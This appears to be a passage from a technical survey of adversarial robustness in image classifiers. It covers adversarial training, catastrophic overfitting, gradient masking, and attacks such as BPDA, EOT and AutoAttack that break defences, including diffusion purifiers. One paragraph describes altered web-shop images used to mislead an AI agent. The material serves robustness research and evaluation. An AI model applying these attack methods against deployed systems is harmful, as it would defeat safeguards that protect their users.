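On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM inputs, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training also lowered the error rate on unaltered digits slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

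The logistic model with w = (1, −2, 3) illustrates this loop. FGSM with ε = 0.1 had moved its input to (0.4, 0.3, 0), where the score was −0.2 and the predicted label was wrong. A descent step on w at this altered input, with η = 1, gives w = (1.220, −1.835, 3). The signs of the weights are unchanged, so the attack produces the same altered input again, but its score is now −0.063. A second descent step raises the score to 0.066. The sign step is the exact worst case for this model, so no change of at most 0.1 per coordinate can now flip the label. Ordinary training on the unaltered input also helps, but less, since its first step raises the worst-case score only to −0.096.

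### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues turned this procedure into a single optimisation problem in 2017:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the engineer's. Similar problems in statistics go back to Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. The attraction is that a low enough inner maximum guarantees that no allowed change can fool the network on that example. PGD, however, only finds a loss that is at most the maximum, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness and not proof.

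For each batch of training examples, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Move every input to a random point within its budget.
2. Run K steps of PGD on the inputs, with θ fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ, with the altered inputs fixed.
4. Subtract η times this gradient from θ.

The loss no longer includes unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each example gets a new random start in the next pass through the data.

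### Why the outer step can ignore the attacker

Step 3 treats the altered inputs as constants, although PGD would have found different inputs for a different θ. The update to θ therefore doesn't account for how the attack would change in response, a limitation Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed. They tried differentiable attacks, such as adding the scaled gradient without taking its sign, but training with these was less effective.

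Changing θ changes the loss at the current worst input and may also move the worst input. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, explains when this movement can be ignored. If the worst input is unique, its movement has a negligible effect on the loss for very small changes in θ, because the loss is level around a peak. The slope of the worst-case loss with respect to θ is then the slope of the ordinary loss with the worst input held fixed.

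Suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6, the attacker's best choice is δ = 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.18. With δ fixed at that value, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is δ, or 0.6. The worst-case loss is θ²/2, and its slope at θ = 0.6 is also 0.6, which agrees with the theorem.

The theorem requires an exact solution to the inner problem. If the search stops at δ = 0, the computed slope is 0 and training stalls, although the worst-case loss is still 0.18. If it stops at δ = −0.2, the slope has the wrong sign and the descent step increases the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same risk of stalling and gives a more general version of the theorem for losses with kinks. That version also requires at least one optimal solution.

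Real networks do not meet these conditions. ReLU units put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. They also pointed out that each local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the training step at least lowers the loss at the adversarial input that PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply but defends the method by its results.

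### Several worst cases at once

Even with an exact inner solution, a descent step can raise the worst-case loss when two inputs are equally bad. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved a claim by Mądry and colleagues, stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that subtracting the gradient at any worst input lowers the worst-case loss. The counterexample uses the loss θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a worst case. Choosing δ = 1 gives a slope of 1, and a descent step with learning rate η moves θ to −η. The worst-case loss is |θ|, so it rises from 0 to η, however small η is. The original proof had shown only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but at a kink it can also rise in the opposite direction.

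In this example θ was already at its best value, but the problem can also occur where improvement is possible. Suppose two altered versions of an image have the same loss, with parameter gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Subtracting η times (2, 1) from the parameters lowers the loss on the first version by 5η but raises it on the second by η. Adding one-third of (2, 1) to two-thirds of (−1, 1) gives (0, 1), and subtracting η times (0, 1) lowers both losses by η. Latorre and colleagues call their method for finding such a direction Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi combines the parameter gradients from several adversarial inputs, using a finite set to approximate the full set of worst cases.

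Near-ties seem to be common. Cevher, who worked on DDi and co-wrote the paper by Robey and colleagues, reports in lecture slides that PGD runs from different starting points end far apart but with similar losses, much as Mądry and colleagues found. The counterexample does not cover near-ties, but they can cause the same problem when the learning rate is finite. Even so, the practical gain from DDi is limited. Latorre and colleagues found that with DDi, robustness rose faster early in training on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and they could not explain why.

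Even solving each side's problem perfectly does not guarantee that training converges. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a linear classifier in a game where the attacker and the engineer take turns making their best reply to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even though the game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium and that equilibrium is robust. The algorithm of Mądry and colleagues changes θ only slightly at each step rather than moving it straight to the best reply, and in their experiments the loss on adversarial inputs fell steadily.

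### What the loop costs

Ordinary training needs one backward pass per batch. Training with the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 needs eight, seven to alter the inputs and one to update the parameters. Training with their 40-step attack on MNIST needs 41.

Training time grows more slowly than the number of backward passes. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports times for training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. Ordinary training took 0.57 hours and training against ten-step PGD took 2.34 hours, about four times as long, although it needs eleven times as many backward passes. Passes that compute only the input gradient take somewhat less time, but that can't account for the whole difference, so the programs probably differed in other ways too.

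Single-step training needs only two passes, which makes it tempting to use FGSM as the inner attack.

### How single-step training collapses

Mądry and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They trained the same wide network in three ways, with these accuracies:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
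| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained against FGSM looks almost immune to it, but PGD fools the network every time. The network is even more accurate on FGSM inputs than on unaltered images, which should not happen if FGSM is finding inputs the network handles badly.

Training can lower the loss on FGSM inputs in two ways. It can flatten the loss throughout the budget, as intended, or it can curve the loss so that it is low where a full-sized step ends. Suppose that moving one input coordinate by δ changes the loss by 40δ − 420δ². With ε = 0.1, FGSM follows the initial slope to δ = 0.1, where the loss is 0.2 lower than at the start. At δ = 0.05, it is 0.95 higher than at the start. PGD with small steps would find this high-loss region, but FGSM steps over it, so the descent step never receives an example from the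 region and training does not remove it.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to the narrow range of inputs that FGSM produces, to which the network can overfit. At small perturbation budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same inputs, and FGSM is then a reasonable training attack. A random start, which makes a small random change to the input before the FGSM step, does not by itself expose a collapsed network. The collapsed network in the table still had 95.0% accuracy against this attack.

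The 2014 results may show a similar problem. The adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM inputs made from its own gradient but 19.6% of those made from the original network's gradient, although a network's own gradient should be better for finding its errors. Goodfellow and colleagues did not test the network with an iterated attack, so the fall in its error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% shows little beyond resistance to FGSM.

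Later researchers called the collapse "catastrophic overfitting". Partway through training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop while the network still withstands the single-step attack.

### Keeping the single step honest

You and Lee compare many of the remedies, which mostly vary where the step starts or penalise a bent loss:

- Free-AT reuses a single backward pass to update both the inputs and the parameters.
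- FGSM-RS starts from a random point within the budget.
- N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and does not clip the result back into the budget.
- FGSM-GA adds a term to the loss that rewards the network when the input gradient at an image points the same way as the gradient at a random point nearby.
- FGSM-PGI saves the change it made to each image and starts from it in the next pass through the data, so that single steps add up over time.

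Their own contribution leaves the attack alone and replaces the loss in the outer step. Write f for the network's logits on the original image, f′ for its logits on the altered one, and p for the softmax probabilities on the original. Let y here be a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits with limited curvature, and You and Lee show that

L(f′) ≤ L(f) + (f′ − f)·(p − y) + ¼‖f′ − f‖².

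Training minimises the right-hand side, the quadratic upper bound (QUB). Suppose an attack changes the logits from (2, 0) to (0.5, 1.5), with the first class correct. The cross-entropy on the altered image is 1.31, while the bound is 0.13 + 0.36 + 1.13, or about 1.61. Most of the bound comes from the last term, which penalises any movement of the logits, including movement that does not push the image towards a wrong label.

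The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last two columns show results from using QUB throughout training.

| Training method | No attack | Robust accuracy | Hours | Robust accuracy with QUB | Hours with QUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-AT | 75.99% | 41.38% | 0.30 | 42.82% | 0.56 |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 | 38.48% | 1.16 |
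| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 | 47.00% | 0.70 |
| FGSM-GA | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 | 47.33% | 3.27 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% | 48.41% | 0.89 | 48.35% | 1.19 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 | 49.91% | 2.64 |

FGSM-PGI matches ten-step PGD in well under half the time, so good single-step training no longer has to sacrifice robustness. FGSM-GA, however, takes longer than the PGD training it is meant to replace. You and Lee also kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. This early stopping is itself a remedy for collapse because it discards whatever happens afterward, so the table cannot show which methods would have collapsed later.

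QUB adds one to two points in most rows but nothing for FGSM-PGI, and it lowers FGSM-RS by almost five. You and Lee suggest that FGSM-RS supplies poor adversarial inputs, so QUB smooths the loss in the wrong places. The inequality is consistent with this, because it bounds the loss at the input the attack found, not at the worst input in the budget, and so cannot make up for a weak attack. QUB also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. A second version, which shifts gradually back to ordinary cross-entropy during training, loses less of that accuracy but usually gains less robustness.

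### From 46% to 74%

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached robust accuracies of just over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, but these results depended on the size of the networks. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits well gave every input the same label when trained against PGD.

The MNIST network also relied on a shortcut that works only on MNIST. Its first layer used 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than apply a brightness threshold to each pixel. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 can raise the background to 0.3 and lower the ink to 0.7, which still leaves a wide gap for a threshold. Colour photographs have no such gap. The thresholds were only part of the defence. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled them on every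 test image.

The main public record of progress since then is the ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*. It tests networks with AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular network. These are the highest robust accuracies in its tables:

| Images | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
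| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

A very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 holds the CIFAR-10 record under L∞. Much of the improvement since 2017 seems to come from more training images. Four entries with the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, reach 57.14% with the standard training images, 65.87% with extra images, 66.10% with computer-generated images and 70.69% with images from a better generator. The four entries come from three papers, so the training recipes may account for part of the difference.

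Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks a different network first, MeanSparse, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The RobustBench tables by Croce and colleagues list the same network at 73.10%. RobustBench aims to report the lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack has achieved, so the lower figure probably comes from a specially designed attack that beat AutoAttack. Bunzel's July 2026 survey found no CIFAR-10 entry under L∞ dated after 2024.

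He also measured how much less accurate robust networks are on unaltered images. For 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks under L∞, he found the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same design. The robust networks were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. On ImageNet, where he could match all 30 networks, the average gap was 8.5 points. Some of the robust networks had extra training data, so adversarial training alone may reduce accuracy by more.

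Croce and colleagues restrict which defences can enter the ranking. The input gradient must generally be non-zero, the network must always give the same output for the same input, and it must not run an optimisation loop to make its prediction. They argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

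## Defences that hide the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so many designers looked for a defence that needed less computation. In 2016 the leading candidate was defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed the year before. It reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The engineer trains two networks, one after the other, and divides the logits in both by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The second network learns from the first network's probabilities instead of plain labels. After training, the engineer sets T back to 1 and uses only the second network.

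Resetting T to 1 stops the attack. Suppose there are two classes, T is 100, and the second network learns to give the true class a probability of 0.982. The logits divided by T must then differ by 4, so the logits must differ by 400. With T at 1, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to 0 and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it did on the network by Atzmon and colleagues. Rescaling the logits changes no labels, so the same inputs are adversarial at both temperatures.

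Carlini and Wagner therefore used a loss on the logits, which bypasses softmax, and their attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, like the SVMs that Han and Rubinstein attacked. A network can also acquire masking during training, as networks trained against FGSM do when they collapse. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied masking that follows from the design of a defence. They called it obfuscated gradients and described three kinds:

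- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some step of the computation has no useful derivative or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence alters the image or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running a network many times before classifying the image. Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change along the way. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000.

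### A stand-in on the backward pass

Many defences put a preprocessor g in front of a trained classifier f, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the model's input gradient is the gradient of f at g(x) multiplied by the derivative of g. If g rounds each pixel, that derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values, where it doesn't exist, so gradient ascent never leaves its starting point.

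When a defence's preprocessor g has no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues attack it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the forward pass, but on the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth function that resembles it. Most preprocessors change an image only slightly, so g(x) is close to x and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then computes the gradient of the classifier f at g(x) and uses it to update x. Researchers had already used this special case, the straight-through estimator, to train networks containing discrete steps.

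The logistic model with w = (1, −2, 3) shows how this works. Suppose a preprocessor rounds every input to the nearest tenth. The true gradient at x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) is zero, but the stand-in gives (−0.401, 0.803, −1.204), the same as without the defence. The attacker takes upward sign steps of 0.04:

| Step | Input x | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 |
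| 1 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.06) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28, 0.02) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) | −0.2 |

The first step leaves the rounded input unchanged, so it seems to have no effect. The second step moves all three inputs past a rounding threshold, and the model makes an error after a total change of 0.08 per input. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is approximate.

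The attacker has to keep the real preprocessor on the forward pass. Replacing it on both passes would mean attacking the undefended classifier and hoping that the result survived preprocessing. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For level k out of l, the attackers used the ramp max(x − k/l, 0), capped at 1. Rounding this ramp up gives the encoding, although the attackers write that rounding it down does. At 0.66 the ramp has a slope of 1 for the first six levels and 0 for the rest, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients for those six levels.

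### Averaging over the randomness

When a defence transforms the image at random, one backward pass gives the gradient for only one draw, but the attacker needs an image that fools the model on most draws. The attacker therefore maximises the average loss over these draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the model several times at each step, with fresh randomness each time, and averages the resulting gradients.

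Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +5 on a quarter of the random draws and −1 on the rest. The average is +0.5, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value. An attacker who uses the sign of a single draw will decrease it three times out of four, and taking more steps tends to move it further in the wrong direction. Averaging ten draws before taking the sign gives the right direction about 76% of the time, and averaging 100 gives it about 98% of the time.

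Xie and colleagues' defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and padded it with zeros to 331 by 331 pixels, which allows 12,528 different results. They tested an attack on a small fixed set of these and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) can avoid working through them all by drawing a new random sample of resizings and paddings at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image on all ten tries.

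### Changing the variable

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two of the defences in the 2018 study, try to replace a suspicious image with a similar one from a model of ordinary images. Defense-GAN's generator turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to search for the z whose picture is closest to x, then classifies that picture. Backpropagating through the whole search gives unusable gradients.

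The attacker can avoid the search by writing the adversarial image as G(z) from the start and minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

over z. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker only has to differentiate through G once. This found adversarial images for every digit, with changes less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

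However, the real defence searches imperfectly, and its errors often moved these images to harmless ones. Against the actual Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA with the identity as the stand-in, which succeeded only 45% of the time. BPDA also broke PixelDefend. The change of variable showed that the principle behind Defense-GAN was unsound, but it did not break either defence as built.

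### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues checked how common the problem was among papers accepted by ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

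| Defence | Images and norm | Problem for the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman) | CIFAR-10, L∞ | Shattered gradient | 0% |
| Detector of unusual neighbourhoods (Ma) | CIFAR-10, L∞ | Shattered gradient | 5% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | ImageNet, L2 | Shattered gradient, some randomness | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon) | CIFAR-10, L∞ | Stochastic gradient | 0% |
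| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | ImageNet, L∞ | Stochastic gradient | 0% |
| PixelDefend (Song) | CIFAR-10, L∞ | Vanishing gradient | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei) | MNIST, L2 | Vanishing gradient | 55% |
| PGD training (Mądry) | CIFAR-10, L∞ | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na) | CIFAR-10, L∞ | None found | 15% |

The L∞ budget was 0.031, about 8/255, except for cascade training, where it was 0.015. The figures for thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend are for each defence alone. Their designers also proposed combining them with adversarial training, but the combinations did no better than adversarial training by itself. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%, well below the 47% for PGD training alone. The encoded network was less robust because it had been trained against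 a weak attack.

Some of the original tests were too weak. Dhillon and colleagues had tested their defence, which switches off parts of the network at random, with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Song and colleagues had ruled out an attack through the whole of PixelDefend because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues reply that an artificial limit on the attacker's computing power is not meaningful, and that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

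Two groups of defenders had better objections. Guo and colleagues, who tried compressing images and rebuilding them from patches of clean ones, pointed out that the patching may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. Ma and colleagues said they had never intended their detector as a defence. The detector measures how an image's neighbours are spread out inside the network, and gradient descent on that measure fails because the set of nearest neighbours keeps changing. But the attackers got past the detector without optimising that measure. They made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

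### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five test results that should make a designer suspect the gradient rather than trust the model:

- A single-step attack beats an iterated one. The iterated attack can follow the loss over many steps, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too and keep the better result, so extra knowledge cannot make the best attack weaker.
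- An attack with no budget succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could swap the image for one of another class, so any failure is a failure of the search.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none. If 100,000 random points are enough to hit an error, a search guided by the loss should not miss it.
- A much larger budget brings few extra errors. The larger budget includes every input in the smaller one, and with enough room every image has an adversarial version.

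The signs are not conclusive. PGD with steps too small for its budget can do worse than FGSM even on a model with a useful gradient. A defence can also pass these checks on one dataset and fail them on another. Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in PGD training when they tested it on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the gradient-free Square Attack later beat gradient attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network. Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein list.

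*Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness tests, checks for masked gradients before the main test. One of the three signals it uses is a comparison between white-box and black-box attacks. Its reported detection rate is 92% "of flagged configurations", which gives little indication of how many masked models it fails to flag.

### AutoAttack as a standard test

Writing a new attack for each defence takes expertise, and the attack's strength depends on who writes it. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It combines APGD on cross-entropy and APGD on targeted DLR with FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

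The four attacks fail on different networks. On a single network, accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 percentage points higher than under the strongest of the four. The largest such gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but under 12 for APGD on targeted DLR.

They ran the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Among the 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. For that model, its result was within 0.03 points of the original test, which had used 180 restarts. Robust accuracy was more than ten points below the published figure for 13 of the 49 models, and more than thirty points below for 8 of them. The worst case was an MNIST network with a published robust accuracy of 64.25% and a true robust accuracy of 0%.

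A network by Xiao and colleagues is a good example of the second warning sign. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB failed on every image the network normally classified correctly, and APGD on targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 32.34%, but Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

For nine models with random parts, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT. They left out FAB because its adversarial inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. Seven of the nine models lost more than ten points of accuracy. The cross-entropy loss worked better than the DLR loss on these models.

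Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Some RobustBench entries have accuracies below their AutoAttack figures, which suggests that attacks tailored to a particular defence can still find more errors.

### Preprocessors that break the assumptions

Some defenders concluded that they had to hide the gradient better. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, observed that the usual form of BPDA needs g(x) to be close to x, while a defence only needs f(g(x)) to give the right label. Their preprocessor could therefore change the image a great deal, provided the classifier still recognised it. They also made it random, so that an attacker would struggle to find another stand-in for it, and non-differentiable, so that EOT would have no gradients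 to average. One version compresses the image and then drops and displaces pixels at random. They report that 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT combined succeeded less than 7% of the time.

That is a good result against one form of the attack, but BPDA allows any differentiable stand-in, and Athalye and colleagues had already combined it with EOT against transformations that were both random and non-differentiable. Qiu and colleagues also tested only targeted attacks. An attacker who will accept any wrong label has an easier task, so 7% is not an upper limit on the errors such a preprocessor allows. Qiu and colleagues invited others to design attacks against it.

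Their point about the identity stand-in was still sound. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how preprocessors change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, and BPDA works well on them. Purifiers that use diffusion models make larger, structured changes even to clean images, and BPDA with the identity is much less effective against them.

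Simple preprocessors remain weak in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested an AI agent that reads images of web-shop pages, which the seller may have altered to mislead it. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence, but 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker used BPDA and EOT with two draws per step.

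### Diffusion models as purifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds random noise to the input to mask any adversarial change, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It resembles PixelDefend but has a far better model of ordinary images. It is also difficult to attack because the purifier is random, runs a network dozens of times, and changes the image too much for the attacker to use the identity function as a stand-in for it.

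Directly backpropagating through the entire purifier takes too much memory. Attackers can use checkpointing, which saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. Early attacks often approximated the gradient instead. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with few steps were vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute. *ADBM* (2024) considered the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient and attacked it using PGD with the full gradient and many EOT samples. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.83% under this attack, compared with 90.49% on unaltered images.

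Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also found faults in the earlier checkpointing code. One was that rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, which produced the gradient of a different computation. They corrected the code and changed how they counted errors. Previous tests had typically purified the final adversarial image once and checked the label. Kassis and colleagues purified it ten times and reported two accuracies. For worst-case accuracy, the attack succeeds if any of the ten results is misclassified. For majority-vote accuracy, the model outputs its most frequent label. GDMP, a related purifier, also uses the original image to guide the denoising.

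| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Corrected full gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The gradient matters a great deal under either count, but so does the choice of count, which depends partly on the application. If someone can submit the same image to a spam filter as often as they like, one error is enough, so the worst case is the right measure. But worst-case accuracy falls as the number of tries grows, even if the attack gets no better. A model that errs on an image 5% of the time has a 60% chance of classifying it correctly on all of ten tries, and a 0.14% chance on all of 128, though a majority vote would almost always be correct. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the proper treatment of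 randomness as still under debate.

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the derivative of a gradient, which standard software does not compute by default. The original test therefore had no meaningful gradient, and the reported robust accuracy of 92.67% was misleading. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivative and measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications. Their worst-case figure is lower, at 2.73%, but depends on 128 tries.

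Researchers also disagree about whether EOT is the right way to attack a purifier. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging over all purifications can mix conflicting gradients, and concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to attack. Kassis and colleagues argue that accurate gradients make such refinements unnecessary, but their own results are mixed. With corrected gradients, the selective attack reduced DiffPure's worst-case accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the plain attack, but it reduced GDMP's majority-vote accuracy only to 25.39%, compared with 16.8%. They treat the first difference as noise, and 256 test images are too few for either difference to settle the matter.

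Kassis and colleagues use a theorem to explain why purification fails. They argue that an attack through the purifier steers the diffusion model into producing adversarial images, rather than only getting adversarial changes past it. Their proof treats the model's parameters as if the attacker were changing them, although they stay fixed. Apart from that, the argument is essentially the chain rule. A differentiable purifier is part of the function under attack, so gradient ascent can exploit its errors along with the classifier's. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion by experiment. When the attacker knows the random numbers in advance, the purifiers show little ability to remove adversarial changes, so most of their robustness comes from randomness. The paper proposes training the diffusion model itself on adversarial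 changes.

Kassis and colleagues built an attack to defeat even a majority vote. It makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily mask, and it reduced every purifier they tested to an accuracy of 3.13% or less. The attack limits the change by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so its results can't be compared directly with the 39.45% above. *TARO* (2026), a later purification method, optimises the image before classification. The smooth attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy, but TARO was substantially more robust. TARO also withstood images made to fool one of those purifiers, though this was an easier test because the attack was not adapted to TARO.

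All these results are harder to check because the attacks require so much computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), researchers first tried to attack a purifier by using a U-net, a network that turns one image into another, as a stand-in for it. This failed, probably because the U-net could not reproduce the purifier's varied outputs. They then used the true gradient and 100 PGD steps, which succeeded only on a weaker version of the purifier with nine denoising steps, leaving a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. Even that attack took two days on two high-end graphics cards.

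### A classifier trained by trial and error

The newest case involves no preprocessor. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from rewards. The network guesses a label and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Half of the time, the guess is chosen uniformly at random.

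On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, while the same network with ordinary training kept 5.00%. During the attack, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the defended one, so each step against the defended network tended to undo part of the previous step. Its gradients were also about a sixth as long as the ordinary network's.

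The 55.77% figure is suspiciously high for a six-layer network without adversarial training, given an L2 budget of 7, which is 14 times the budget in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. When Zou and colleagues made adversarial images on the ordinary network and transferred them to the reward-trained one, its accuracy was 8.29%, more than 40 points lower than under the white-box attack, even though the transfer attack was black-box. The reward-trained network's advantage also almost disappeared under two other attacks. The two networks scored 16.71% and 15.42% under APGD on cross-entropy, and 11.96% and 11.6% under Square Attack.

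Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the training disrupts the search without removing the adversarial inputs. They propose combining it with adversarial training. The combined network did better than one with ordinary adversarial training, at 36.27% against 24.87% under APGD and 32.41% against 19.55% under Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so the improvement is probably not due to gradient masking alone.

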